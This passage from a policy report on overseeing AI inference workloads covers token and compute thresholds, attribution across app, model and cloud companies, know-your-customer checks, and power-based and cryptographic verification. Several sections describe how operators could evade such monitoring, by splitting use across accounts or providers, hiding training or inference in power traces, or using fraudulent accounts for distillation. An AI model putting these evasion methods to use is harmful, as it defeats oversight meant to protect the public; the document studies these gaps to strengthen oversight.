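Caputo leaves open whether the trigger applies to a service, a customer or a job. If it applied to services, cloud companies would have to report any popular model within weeks or months. If it applied to customers, they would report only a few very large ones, and if it applied to jobs, they would report almost nothing.

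The exemption for trusted parties makes most sense if the trigger applies to customers or jobs. If it applied to services, the exemption could remove the largest workloads from the reports, because the developer of a popular model would be an obvious trusted party. That might suit Caputo, who wants to find unusual spending that could give a model dangerous capabilities, but it would defeat the purpose of deployment oversight.

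Tying the trigger to training also has the odd effect of letting models designed for heavy use process more tokens before anyone has to report them. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer with a fixed training budget gets the best model from about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would be trained on 2 trillion tokens, and at 1 trillion tokens a day it would reach the trigger in six days. But a developer that expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model on many more tokens, because the smaller model needs less compute to run. The extra training raises the number of tokens the model can process before it reaches the trigger.

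Caputo acknowledges that the system would be more intrusive than counting training runs, since someone would have to find out what customers were using the compute for. He adds that it might also fail technically if people could obtain dangerous capabilities with too little inference to stand out from harmless use. The calculation for a single job suggests that the second problem is serious.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

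As AI use grows, a fixed token threshold covers more parties, so one that picks out the largest workloads this year may not do so next year. China is an extreme case. At the beginning of 2025, the country was processing just over 1 trillion tokens a day, according to National Data Administration figures in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (Tang, 2026). A rule for companies above 1 trillion tokens a day could have applied to one company at most, and probably to none. By June 2026, the national total was above 500 trillion a day, according to TechNode, so a company at the threshold would have had less than 0.2 per cent of it.

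Efficiency affects a FLOP threshold in the opposite direction. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. The estimates concern training, but a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one also takes less compute to run. Suppose the example service keeps giving the same people equally good answers, but the compute it needs falls by a factor of three each year. The time it takes to reach 10^25 FLOP would grow from 50 days to 150 and then to 450. A rule that applied at 10^25 FLOP a year would stop covering the service in the third year, even though the service's effect on the public hadn't changed.

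Better chips have a similar effect on hardware thresholds. If a new accelerator performs twice as many useful operations a second, the service needs 5,800 accelerators instead of 11,600. Converting to H100 equivalents corrects for faster chips, but not for more efficient models. A threshold in dollars also drifts as prices fall. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost per unit of inference fell by 90 per cent in 18 months. At that rate, customers who paid $2 million a day for the example service would pay $200,000 for the same number of tokens 18 months later.

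Growth in use and gains in efficiency could offset each other in a FLOP threshold, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware as a limitation of governing AI through compute, and recommend that policymakers periodically reconsider which technologies they control. A threshold for inference would probably need frequent revision. China's token count grew about a hundredfold in 2025, so even a yearly review could have left a token threshold badly out of date.

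A relative rule, such as one covering the 20 largest workloads or any workload above 1 per cent of the national total, would adjust by itself. It would also match the definition of deployment oversight, which sets no absolute size. However, to identify the 20 largest workloads, an authority would have to hear from enough smaller parties to be sure that none of them belongs on the list. A company near the cutoff also couldn't know in advance whether the rule covers it. One solution would be for the authority to set a fairly low reporting threshold, revise it each year, and rank the companies that report.

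### Published token totals

Google publishes two token figures that cover different things. The monthly total covers "all its surfaces", meaning its products as a whole, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). The per-minute rate covers customers' direct use of Google's own models through its programming interfaces, according to the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

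The Chinese count covers the whole country. Official reports call it the number of "token calls", but it counts tokens, not requests. The administration's head, Liu Liehong, gave the figure for March 2026 in a speech. Zhang (2026), who covered the speech in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, notes that no independent data was immediately available to verify the figure.

| What the figure covers | Date | Published figure | Tokens per day |
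|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | about 16 trillion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | about 105 trillion |
| Google, customers' direct use | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion a minute | about 10 trillion |
| Google, customers' direct use | Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | about 46 trillion |
| China, whole country | End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 100 trillion |
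| China, whole country | March 2026 | over 140 trillion a day | over 140 trillion |
| China, whole country | June 2026 | over 500 trillion a day | over 500 trillion |

Sam Altman's 2024 figure for OpenAI was about 100 billion words a day. It is in words rather than tokens, and it is too old to compare with any of these figures. Google's monthly total was 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and had grown more than 300-fold by May 2026.

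A reader who saw only one of Google's figures could misjudge the size of its workload by a factor of three or more. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put customers' direct use at about 22 billion tokens a minute, or 32 trillion a day, which is less than a third of the total for all products two months earlier. That total includes services that Google runs for its own users. Customers' direct use is work that Google performs for other companies, so an authority would have to decide whose workload it is.

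The Chinese figures are harder to interpret. The count rose by about 40 per cent between the end of 2025 and March 2026, then more than tripled by June. By comparison, customers' direct use of Google's models rose by less than 40 per cent between the first and second quarters. TechNode doesn't name the body that issued the June figure or explain the jump. Use may have grown that fast, or what the count includes may have changed.

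Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) takes its total from a survey by the administration, and that total averages 58 trillion tokens a day. If daily use had grown linearly from 1 trillion to 100 trillion over the year, the average would have been about 50 trillion. At a constant percentage rate, it would have been only about 21 trillion. Either most of the growth came early in the year or the survey and the daily count measure different things. Xinhua describes the daily figures as separate data.

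None of these totals includes model sizes, so converting them into compute involves a lot of guesswork. If Google's 105 trillion tokens a day all came from models with 100 billion active parameters, Google would need about 1.2 million accelerators under the example's assumptions. That is three quarters of the 1.6 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind could use for all purposes at the end of 2025. Google has other accelerators too, but the average token probably comes from a smaller model or from a cache. Models with 10 billion active parameters would need about 120,000 accelerators.

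## Whose workload it is and who holds the records

An authority can do little with a count of tokens or accelerator-hours until someone links it to a company. This can be difficult because several companies usually take part in a single inference workload, and each keeps records of a different part.

### One request, three sets of records

Suppose someone asks a question in a tax-return app. The app company buys access to a model from a model provider, which rents its accelerators from a cloud company. The question is 50 tokens long, but the app adds instructions and the user's figures, and sends 5,000 tokens to the model provider. The model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and each accelerator performs 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 7,500 tokens take 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, or about 7.5 seconds of one accelerator's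 time.

| Party | What its records can show | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| App company | The user's account, the question, the answer, the tokens it paid for | Which accelerators ran the model |
| Model provider | The app company's account, the text sent and returned, the model, the tokens of each kind | Who the user is, unless the app passes this on |
| Cloud company | The model provider's account, the accelerators rented, the hours, the power drawn | The app company, the user, the text |

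The model provider could keep all the text, because its software processes it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a company operating an AI system has access to the inputs in principle but may choose not to store them. The cloud company needs to know how much hardware a customer uses to bill them, but cloud services are designed so that it typically can't inspect the customer's code or data, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

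If a rule required every company involved in AI inference to report it, all three would report this request. The app company and the model provider would each count 7,500 tokens, and the cloud company would count 7.5 accelerator-seconds. An authority that converted these figures to FLOP and added them would get three times the true amount. If the rule instead applied to "companies that use AI models", each could argue that the rule covered someone else. The app company doesn't operate a model, the model provider is only serving a customer, and the cloud company only rents out machines.

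The definition of an inference workload covers what a party runs or has run for it, so the request counts in two workloads. The model provider runs the model, and the app company has it run. The cloud company does neither, since its customer decides what to do with the machines. If the authority keeps one list of companies that run models and another of companies that have models run for them, the overlap is a problem only when someone adds the two lists together, for instance to work out whether a company has more than 1 per cent of the national total. A company that runs a model for its own purposes belongs on both lists.

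The first list also shows which companies could affect the most people by changing a model or suffering an outage, while the second shows whose products and agents depend most on models.

When a cloud company sells access to another developer's model, as Google does with Anthropic's Claude models, it runs the model itself. Ansari reports that for some Claude models, Google logs prompts and responses for 60 days under its own terms, whatever Anthropic's policy is. On the first list, this use of Claude would count towards Google's workload. To find the total use of Claude, someone would have to collect figures from every company that hosts it and add them up by model rather than by company.

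### Resellers, subsidiaries and false accounts

A reseller gives its customers access to models from many providers through one account. Suppose it passes on 200 billion tokens a day to ten model providers for 5,000 customers. Each provider sees a single customer that uses, on average, 20 billion tokens a day. The reseller would rank high on the second list, although it has little to do with what anyone uses the models for. One of its customers might be using 30 billion tokens a day through the reseller and another 30 billion directly from a model provider, which would know about only half of that customer's workload.

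The simplest solution is to treat the reseller as a provider, with the same duty to identify and report its own large customers. The US government took a similar approach in its proposed customer-identification rule for cloud services, which also covered foreign resellers. But a reseller may be small or based abroad, and may itself sell to other resellers, which weakens this approach. An authority can at least require model providers to say which of their large customers are resellers, so that it knows where its information is incomplete.

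When a developer runs models for its own research, the workload is clearly its own, but no outside party has a separate record of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. If each wrote 50 tokens a second without pausing, they would produce about 130 billion tokens a day, roughly an eighth of the volume of a service that processes a trillion tokens a day. The true figure could be much lower, because agents spend time waiting for programs to run, or higher, because they also read a great deal of text.

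A cloud company that rented hardware to Anthropic would see how many accelerators it was using, but not how many were serving the public and how many were working on the next model. Only the developer can separate the two, and it has no invoices for its internal use. It could create internal accounts and count their tokens as it does a customer's, provided that the agents run on a system that counts tokens.

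The papers on intermediaries and agents both cover internal use. Chan and colleagues count an agent as deployed even if only the organisation that developed it can use it. They add that information about such use may be especially important when society depends on the organisation, as with a bank or a cloud company. Heim and colleagues write that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape their proposed rules by calling its computing "internal" or by not listing itself as a customer.

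Reports should give both the subsidiary's figure and the name of its parent, so that the authority can decide whether to add up the workloads of companies under common control. Forty subsidiaries that each use 5 billion tokens a day have a combined workload of 200 billion, but a rule that covered only legal entities above 10 billion would miss all of them. To decide which subsidiaries to count together, an authority could use the boundary that large groups already draw for their consolidated accounts. However, an investment firm may control dozens of unrelated companies, and treating their combined total as one actor's workload would be misleading if nobody plans or manages the use of AI across the group.

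Honest companies will usually say who owns them, but a party that wants to avoid attention can open many accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the accusation to Anthropic.

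Together, these exchanges may not have been a large workload. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, they come to 160 billion tokens, which the trillion-token service would process in under four hours. An authority looking only for the largest workloads would have had no reason to notice them. But someone could hide a much larger workload behind the same number of accounts. If each account used 10 million tokens a day, about as much as a programmer with a busy agent, the total would be 240 billion a day. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost $480,000 a day, and the payments might be easier to link to each other than the names on the accounts.

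### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. There are far fewer companies with enough hardware for frontier AI than there are banks, and each typically serves several AI companies. The paper gives compute providers four roles.

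As *securers*, they protect the models and data on their machines. They already guard their buildings and networks, and the paper describes this protection as adequate against opportunistic attackers but not against a well-resourced state. This role matters for deployment oversight mainly because a thief could run a stolen model on hardware nobody monitors.

As *record keepers*, compute providers retain information about who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. As *verifiers*, they check a customer's identity and whether its use of the hardware matches what it declared. As *enforcers*, they slow down or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

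Deployment oversight depends most on record keeping, with some verification. It also requires reporting, which the paper treats separately. In many cases, the paper proposes that compute providers keep the records and hand them over only when existing law lets a government demand them, for example with a warrant. But an authority that wants to know who has the largest workloads doesn't yet know whose records to ask for, so it needs regular reports, at least on the largest customers.

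The paper's account of what compute providers know is based on privacy policies, other public documents and interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers already collect names, payment details, the hardware each customer requests and the hours of use. They also monitor power and network traffic, and some monitor how busy individual accelerators are. A customer can fake much of the personal information, but faking the billing records is very hard or impossible because the provider creates them.

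From these records, a compute provider can calculate what the authors call a compute budget:

compute budget = accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that the accelerators achieve. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. At full utilisation, the compute budget is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the most the customer could have used. At 20 per cent, it is 5.2 × 10^24. The provider can improve the estimate with measurements from the chips. But a compute budget covers everything the customer did, so telling inference from training takes further technical evidence.

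The paper's definition of a compute provider also limits the budget's use for deployment oversight. The definition covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like, but excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. The authors say the same roles could be extended to such services. Under this definition, the cloud company in the tax example would report the model provider, and nobody would report the app company. Compute providers' records can help with the first list, of companies that run models, but an authority needs model providers' records for the second.

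Companies that own their hardware are a problem even for the first list. The authors include them, so a company such as Meta would count as its own compute provider. But an intermediary is valuable because it is independent of the company it reports on, and these companies would be reporting on themselves.

### Know your customer

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper, proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to identify customers who develop advanced AI. The idea comes from finance, where banks must establish who their customers are before handling their money. The proposal applies to customers with access to large amounts of compute, so a student who rents one accelerator for an afternoon would be exempt.

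For high-risk customers, a bank also looks for the "beneficial owner", the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls the customer, and may commission an intelligence report. Heim and colleagues think similar checks may be necessary when a well-funded customer is trying to hide its identity. They consider these checks practical because so few customers need frontier-scale hardware.

Ansari raises the difficulty that inference consists of huge numbers of small requests. This matters if an authority wants to know who is behind each request, but to find the largest workloads, it only has to know who holds the largest accounts. A company that sends a billion requests a day may still have one contract and one monthly bill.

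### What model providers already count

Ansari's survey is the most detailed account of what model providers could tell an authority. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring inference, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful and seven for restricting what models or customers do. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale of readiness:

- **Currently deployable:** a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
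- **Near-term:** the technology exists but needs about two to three years of integration or expansion.
- **Requires R&D:** important components are missing and may take five to ten years.
- **Speculative:** the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty get the top rating, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative.

The ratings rest on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, as it stood on 22 May 2026. Ansari used keyword searches to confirm that each feature appeared in the documents but did not read them in full. Amazon's user guide alone has about 4,800 pages. The survey is good evidence that the companies say they offer these features, but it did not test whether the features work as described. It excludes Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that it largely repackages OpenAI's models. That is reasonable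 for a study of features, but it leaves a gap for attribution because Microsoft holds its own records of who uses those models.

A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the others, with the second rater more cautious both times. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises small differences less than large ones. Without the weighting, kappa is 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. The check suggests that two people can apply the scale similarly, but both could still be wrong about what the companies' systems do.

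A rating of "currently deployable" means that a commercial basis for the mechanism exists, not that a regulator could rely on the results. Four of the six monitoring mechanisms have this rating, and all four would be useful for deployment oversight.

The most important record is **usage accounting**. All four companies count the tokens in each request for billing, and an authority could ask for the same totals by customer. Customers' incentive to complain about being overcharged provides some check on overcounting, but no customer would complain if a provider reported too few tokens to an authority. Internal use may not be billed.

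**Reasoning-token accounting** means counting a model's reasoning tokens separately from its answer tokens, and newly processed text separately from cached text. Separate counts help convert tokens into compute. OpenAI shows customers of its reasoning models the number of reasoning tokens and a summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself, so customers can't easily check the count.

**Regional tracking** generally records the region that received or routed a request, not the location of the accelerator that processed it. Ansari's own evidence is mixed. Amazon can log requests by region, and Anthropic lets customers choose between processing in the United States and anywhere. OpenAI lets eligible customers set a region for a project but has no built-in way to monitor where each request ran. Ansari's "deployable" rating seems generous for deciding which country a workload belongs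 to.

**Account identity** links requests to the customer responsible. Ansari distinguishes this from a full know-your-customer check. A provider can know which account sent a request without knowing who controls it. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances, and its report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that many such accounts can get past ordinary registration.

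One of the other two monitoring mechanisms would classify requests by the parts of the model they activate, and the other would measure the energy each request uses. None of the four companies offers either to customers.

Ansari also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism, combining three levels of capability with four roles (developer, deployer, user and someone who modifies a model) to get twelve cases. By Ansari's ratings, which nobody independently checked, usage accounting is adequate in three cases, partly adequate in one and inadequate in two, and the other six don't apply. Account identity does slightly worse. Neither works against a state that runs models on its own hardware, since it has no reason to use an outside provider's meter.

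Providers already sort their customers by size. Ansari describes how OpenAI raises an organisation's limits through a series of tiers as it spends more, with the highest tier requiring $1,000 in payments. Anthropic's standard tiers stop at $200,000 a month, and customers who want to spend more have to arrange monthly invoicing. In 2025, OpenAI publicly recognised its largest token users. A provider that can do this can give an authority a list of its largest customers, but combining the lists of several providers is difficult.

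### Records of individual agents

Token counts show how much an account used, but not what an agent did with the tokens. Chan and colleagues examine three ways to learn more. An agent identifier would show other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. If an agent booked a flight, for example, its request to the airline could include an ID. Activity logs would record what the agent did, and real-time monitoring would analyse its behaviour as it happened. Chan and colleagues want more research on the drawbacks of these measures before anyone adopts them.

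The company that operates an agent can generally see all its outputs, while an airline where the agent books a flight sees only the part that concerns the booking. If the agent made a mistake, an identifier could help the airline find the operator, and the operator could use its logs to trace what led to it. This is stronger attribution than a monthly token total provides.

Identifiers and logs are less useful for ranking workloads. An agent can start other agents to do parts of its task, and the authors note that there are no methods to detect this. For the same work and the same number of tokens, one operator might report a single agent and another might report a hundred. An authority that wanted to find the largest workloads could therefore count tokens without collecting identifiers and logs, which record much more about what people are doing.

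### A reporting scheme in five steps

Suppose an authority wants to know about every party for which providers process more than 10 billion tokens a day. It could build a scheme from the records providers already keep, but each step would involve a difficult choice.

To identify customers, providers could check everyone who opens an account or wait until a customer reaches a certain size. Checking everyone would be expensive and would affect millions of people whose use is tiny. Waiting costs little, because providers usually know their largest customers already. At $2 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens a day cost about $600,000 a month. An Anthropic customer would need an invoicing arrangement to spend that much, unless it split the work among at least three organisations that each stayed within the standard spending limit. Identification fails if the customer is a shell company or splits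 its work among so many accounts that none is large enough to check.

A provider can add up a customer's workload across accounts that share an owner, a payment method or a business address. It can't see what the same customer buys elsewhere, so only the authority or some shared body can add up the figures from different providers. That body would need a common identifier for each customer, such as a company registration number, because "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Holdings" may or may not be the same business.

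Providers would also have to report customers well below the final threshold. If a party spreads T tokens a day over n providers, at least one provider must handle T/n or more. So to catch a party that divides 10 billion tokens a day among up to five providers, the authority needs each provider to report customers who use 2 billion or more. It can then ask the other four about every name it receives. Allowing for 20 providers would lower the reporting level to 500 million, and the authority would have to check many more companies whose total use turns out to be below the final threshold. The method fails when one of the providers is abroad and doesn't have to answer.

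The authority has to choose a period for the threshold as well as an amount. Heim and colleagues recommend that compute providers estimate both the total compute a customer uses and the rate at which it uses it, since a developer could train one model in stages at different providers. A company could split inference in the same way. If it used 10 billion tokens a day but changed providers every month, it would use only about 300 billion tokens at each, less than a tenth of the 3.65 trillion it would use in a year. It might therefore stay below an annual threshold at every provider, but measuring its daily rate would reveal the scale of its use straight away.

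Any published threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Bank customers do this when they split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid an automatic report, which is called structuring. Ansari points out that financial regulators adjust their thresholds instead of fixing them in law. That helps when a threshold is out of date, but not much when customers can adjust just as quickly.

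The duty to report could fall on the company that has the workload or on its providers. The company knows about its subsidiaries, its accounts with different providers and the models it runs internally, but it may want to keep its total low. A provider is more independent, but it sees only its own share of the workload and may not want to upset a large customer. Requiring both to report would cost more but would let the authority compare their figures.

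To prevent double counting, each report should state whether the company ran the models, had another company run them or resold access to them, and name the other companies involved. In the tax example, the model provider would name the app company as a customer and the cloud company as a supplier. The authority could then match their reports and count the computation once on each list. Matching will be unreliable if one company reports tokens and another reports accelerator-hours, so the authority would have to choose a common unit or a way to convert between them.

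Even then, the scheme is weakest for internal use on a company's own hardware. The company would report as both the user and the owner of the hardware, so the authority would have no figure from anyone else to compare.

When two reports disagree, the authority can ask the company to explain. Many discrepancies will have innocent causes, such as a recent merger or a different way of counting cached tokens. Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, while riskier ones may call for continuous monitoring. If a customer has broken the rules, the compute provider could restrict that customer's access to compute.

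Deployment oversight is meant to produce an accurate list of who runs the largest inference workloads, so it needs only questions and checks. It doesn't need the power to cut off access, which would be risky to use. If the authority had wrongly linked two companies, it could shut down a service that many people depend on. The provider would also have to give up one of its largest customers, and a company that runs its own hardware would have to cut itself off.

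## Checking reports against physical and cryptographic evidence

When a developer uses its own chips internally, no second report exists, so an authority would need evidence that is hard to fake. Researchers are working on physical evidence, such as the electricity that accelerators draw, and on cryptographic evidence, which can show that a chip ran certain software or that an answer came from a certain model. Most of them want to detect secret training, so their results apply only partly to a list of the largest inference workloads.

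### Why training and inference leave different traces

Workload classification means inferring from technical signals whether hardware is doing training, inference or something else. It works because training involves steps that inference doesn't. Both include a forward pass, in which the model processes text and computes its predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then an update, which changes the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

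Training differs from inference in its power use, memory use and network traffic. Training repeatedly updates the model's parameters, and each update mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so power dips briefly. Training also fills memory with intermediate results and proposed changes to the parameters, which inference doesn't need. When thousands of accelerators train one model together, they exchange their proposed changes at every step. Their combined power rises while they compute and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that takes about a second. Inference usually has no shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

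Compute providers already record some of the necessary data, such as power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an earlier classifier that combined such data with readings of how busy the processors and memory were, and identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari rates classification as deployable now if customers cooperate and near-term if they don't.

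### Four experiments from 2026

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested a classifier that uses only readings NVIDIA chips already provide. Every second, it records nine values, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. The researchers ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others (16 elsewhere in the paper), such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine chip models. The classifier distinguished training from the other workloads with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

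The classifier mistook other work for training in 3.06 per cent of the short periods it examined. At that rate, a single check of 10,000 accelerators that were all serving customers would wrongly flag about 300 of them. An authority could reduce these false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier would then miss more training.

The operator's software reports these readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them unless the chip had protections that don't yet exist. The problem is smaller in the cloud, where the provider can take the readings itself and the customer can't alter them.

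An outside sensor does not rely on the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) describes a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200, a recent NVIDIA accelerator. Gargiulo and Kulp used it to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, at 10 million readings a second. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. But the probe measures only one accelerator, and the service in the earlier example, which processes a trillion tokens a day, would need about 11,600 accelerators.

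One meter for a whole facility would be much more practical. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) tried to find the one-second rhythm of training in a facility's total power. The rhythm speeds up and slows down, so they used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal. It detected at least 96 per cent of openly run training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Checking a facility every five minutes would still produce about three false alarms a day, so they also devised a test that combines many observations.

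All of this power data was simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with measurements from real facilities. They also warn that some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may use power in a pattern similar to training. A company that does a lot of batch work could therefore cause more false alarms than the simulation produced.

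*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the November experiment, in which a detector learned the electrical signature of the operator's declared work, rather than that of training, and flagged anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a single small model with 168 million parameters. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds.

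It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, so the test included less than half an hour of inference. Kimpson calculates that such a short test is consistent with a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour during inference.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recording of the declared work. When the reference left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which would at least alert inspectors to a problem. With a different flaw in the reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor on work they know to be training.

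All four experiments also covered operators who try to hide their training:

| Experiment | Training detected when the operator tried to hide it |
|---|---|
| June, built-in readings | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar methods of hiding; 43–87% for the hardest group |
| September, probe on one accelerator | At least 99% for three methods; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| October, simulated facility power | As little as 27% of five-minute observations; at least 87% of runs within a day |
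| November, comparison with declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second periods; all 188 hidden episodes |

These rates cannot be compared directly, because each experiment used different hardware and hiding methods. In November, the researchers also did not adapt their hiding methods to the detector, and they left out the type that had worked best against the earlier classifiers. A company with billions of dollars at stake might find better hiding methods than a few researchers did.

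Hiding training can also be expensive. In small-scale tests for the October study, the methods that best hid training from the facility meter required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. This would discourage a developer whose training run already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

None of the four experiments measures how much inference an operator runs, with which model, or for whom. They test for training disguised as inference, but a company trying to stay off a list of the largest inference workloads would disguise its inference as something else.

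A classifier could still help check the amount of inference, because an authority could count the accelerators that are not training. Suppose a developer has 6,000 accelerators doing training and 4,000 doing inference. With the error rates from the June experiment, the classifier would miss 66 of those doing training and wrongly label 122 of the others as training, so it would count 3,944 as not training. This is only 1.4 per cent too low, because the two kinds of error partly offset each other. Repeated checks would give an estimate of accelerator-hours, which the authority could compare with the developer's report.

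This would work only if the developer didn't try to interfere. Nobody in these experiments disguised inference as training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham deliberately left out operators who imitate training, since someone hiding training would gain nothing by it. Under deployment oversight, disguising inference as training would be an obvious thing to try, and it might be easier than hiding training because inference has no backward pass or updates to conceal.

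A second paper by the same three researchers deals directly with quantity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much undeclared computation could take place without making a facility's energy use look suspicious. The difficulty is that an operation doesn't take a fixed amount of energy. It depends on the format of the numbers, where in memory they are, and the voltage of the chip, all of which the operator controls. The most that an operator could hide is:

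hidden operations = ((r_high − r_low) × D + E) / r_hidden

Here D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each could plausibly take, r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could take, and E is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as cooling. Suppose E is zero, a declared operation takes between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden one takes 1. An operator that declares 100 operations could use 100 units on them and another 50 units on 50 hidden ones. The meter would show 150 units, the same as if the declared operations had used 1.5 units each. The hidden operations must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free on the machine.

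On NVIDIA's A100, an older accelerator, the limit on hidden work was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity in the worst case. It can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a theoretical maximum, but the researchers also found an actual way to run the machine that hid at least 41 per cent. Power readings alone are therefore a poor measure of how much computation took place. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the authority re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. In a facility with 10,000 accelerators, that would still equal the full capacity of 590 of them.

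This paper is more relevant to deployment oversight than the four detection experiments, because the hidden computation could just as well be unreported inference. But because the result covers every kind of computation, it can put a limit on how much a company left out of its report without showing whether the missing part was inference.

Electricity use can still reveal a very large discrepancy. The service that processes a trillion tokens a day draws about 17 megawatts. If a company reported only that service but its data centres drew 100 megawatts, the authority could ask what the other 83 were for. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse checks like this one.

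Physical traces are less promising for identifying the model. Kimpson's November experiment used the same small model throughout, so it doesn't show whether a detector could tell two models apart. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the detector flagged all the prompt reading, even though the model was the same. Signatures are therefore fairly specific, and a company serving dozens of models to customers with varied needs would have to record a great many of them.

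A data center's power use doesn't show who its customers are, so physical evidence can't distinguish a developer's internal use from its service to the public.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some AI chips can already produce signed statements about the software they run, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it verifies its basic software, computes a short identifier for the program, and signs the identifier with the key. An authority can then confirm that a genuine chip produced the statement and that the program matches one it has approved.

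If the approved program recorded the model's parameters and counted tokens, the statement could prove which model the chip ran and how many tokens it processed. To identify customers, the program would also have to record their accounts. Attestation covers only the chips that produce statements. A company could provide accurate statements from 10,000 accelerators and run unreported inference on another 5,000, so the authority would also need a complete list of the company's hardware.

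Ansari rates attestation built on existing commercial features as near-term. These features protect cloud customers from each other and from the provider. The authority, however, would need attestation that resists physical tampering by an operator who owns the chip, which Ansari rates as requiring research and development.

Scale is another obstacle. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the secure modes of accelerators did not yet support workloads spread over several chips, although NVIDIA had said a later generation would. A single copy of a large model can need a few dozen chips, so the limit would affect inference as well as training.

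Chips could also keep a count of their own operations that the operator can't alter. This would measure the amount of computation directly, though it wouldn't show whether the computation was training or inference. NVIDIA's H100 already has operation counters, but they are meant for debugging software and offer little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

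### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. To use one for inference, the company first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of parameters without disclosing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters or trusting the company's hardware.

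A cryptographic proof would establish which model produced an answer, which is useful if a company might test one model and deploy another. It would be little help in measuring the size of a workload, because a company could supply proofs for a million answers without disclosing a billion others.

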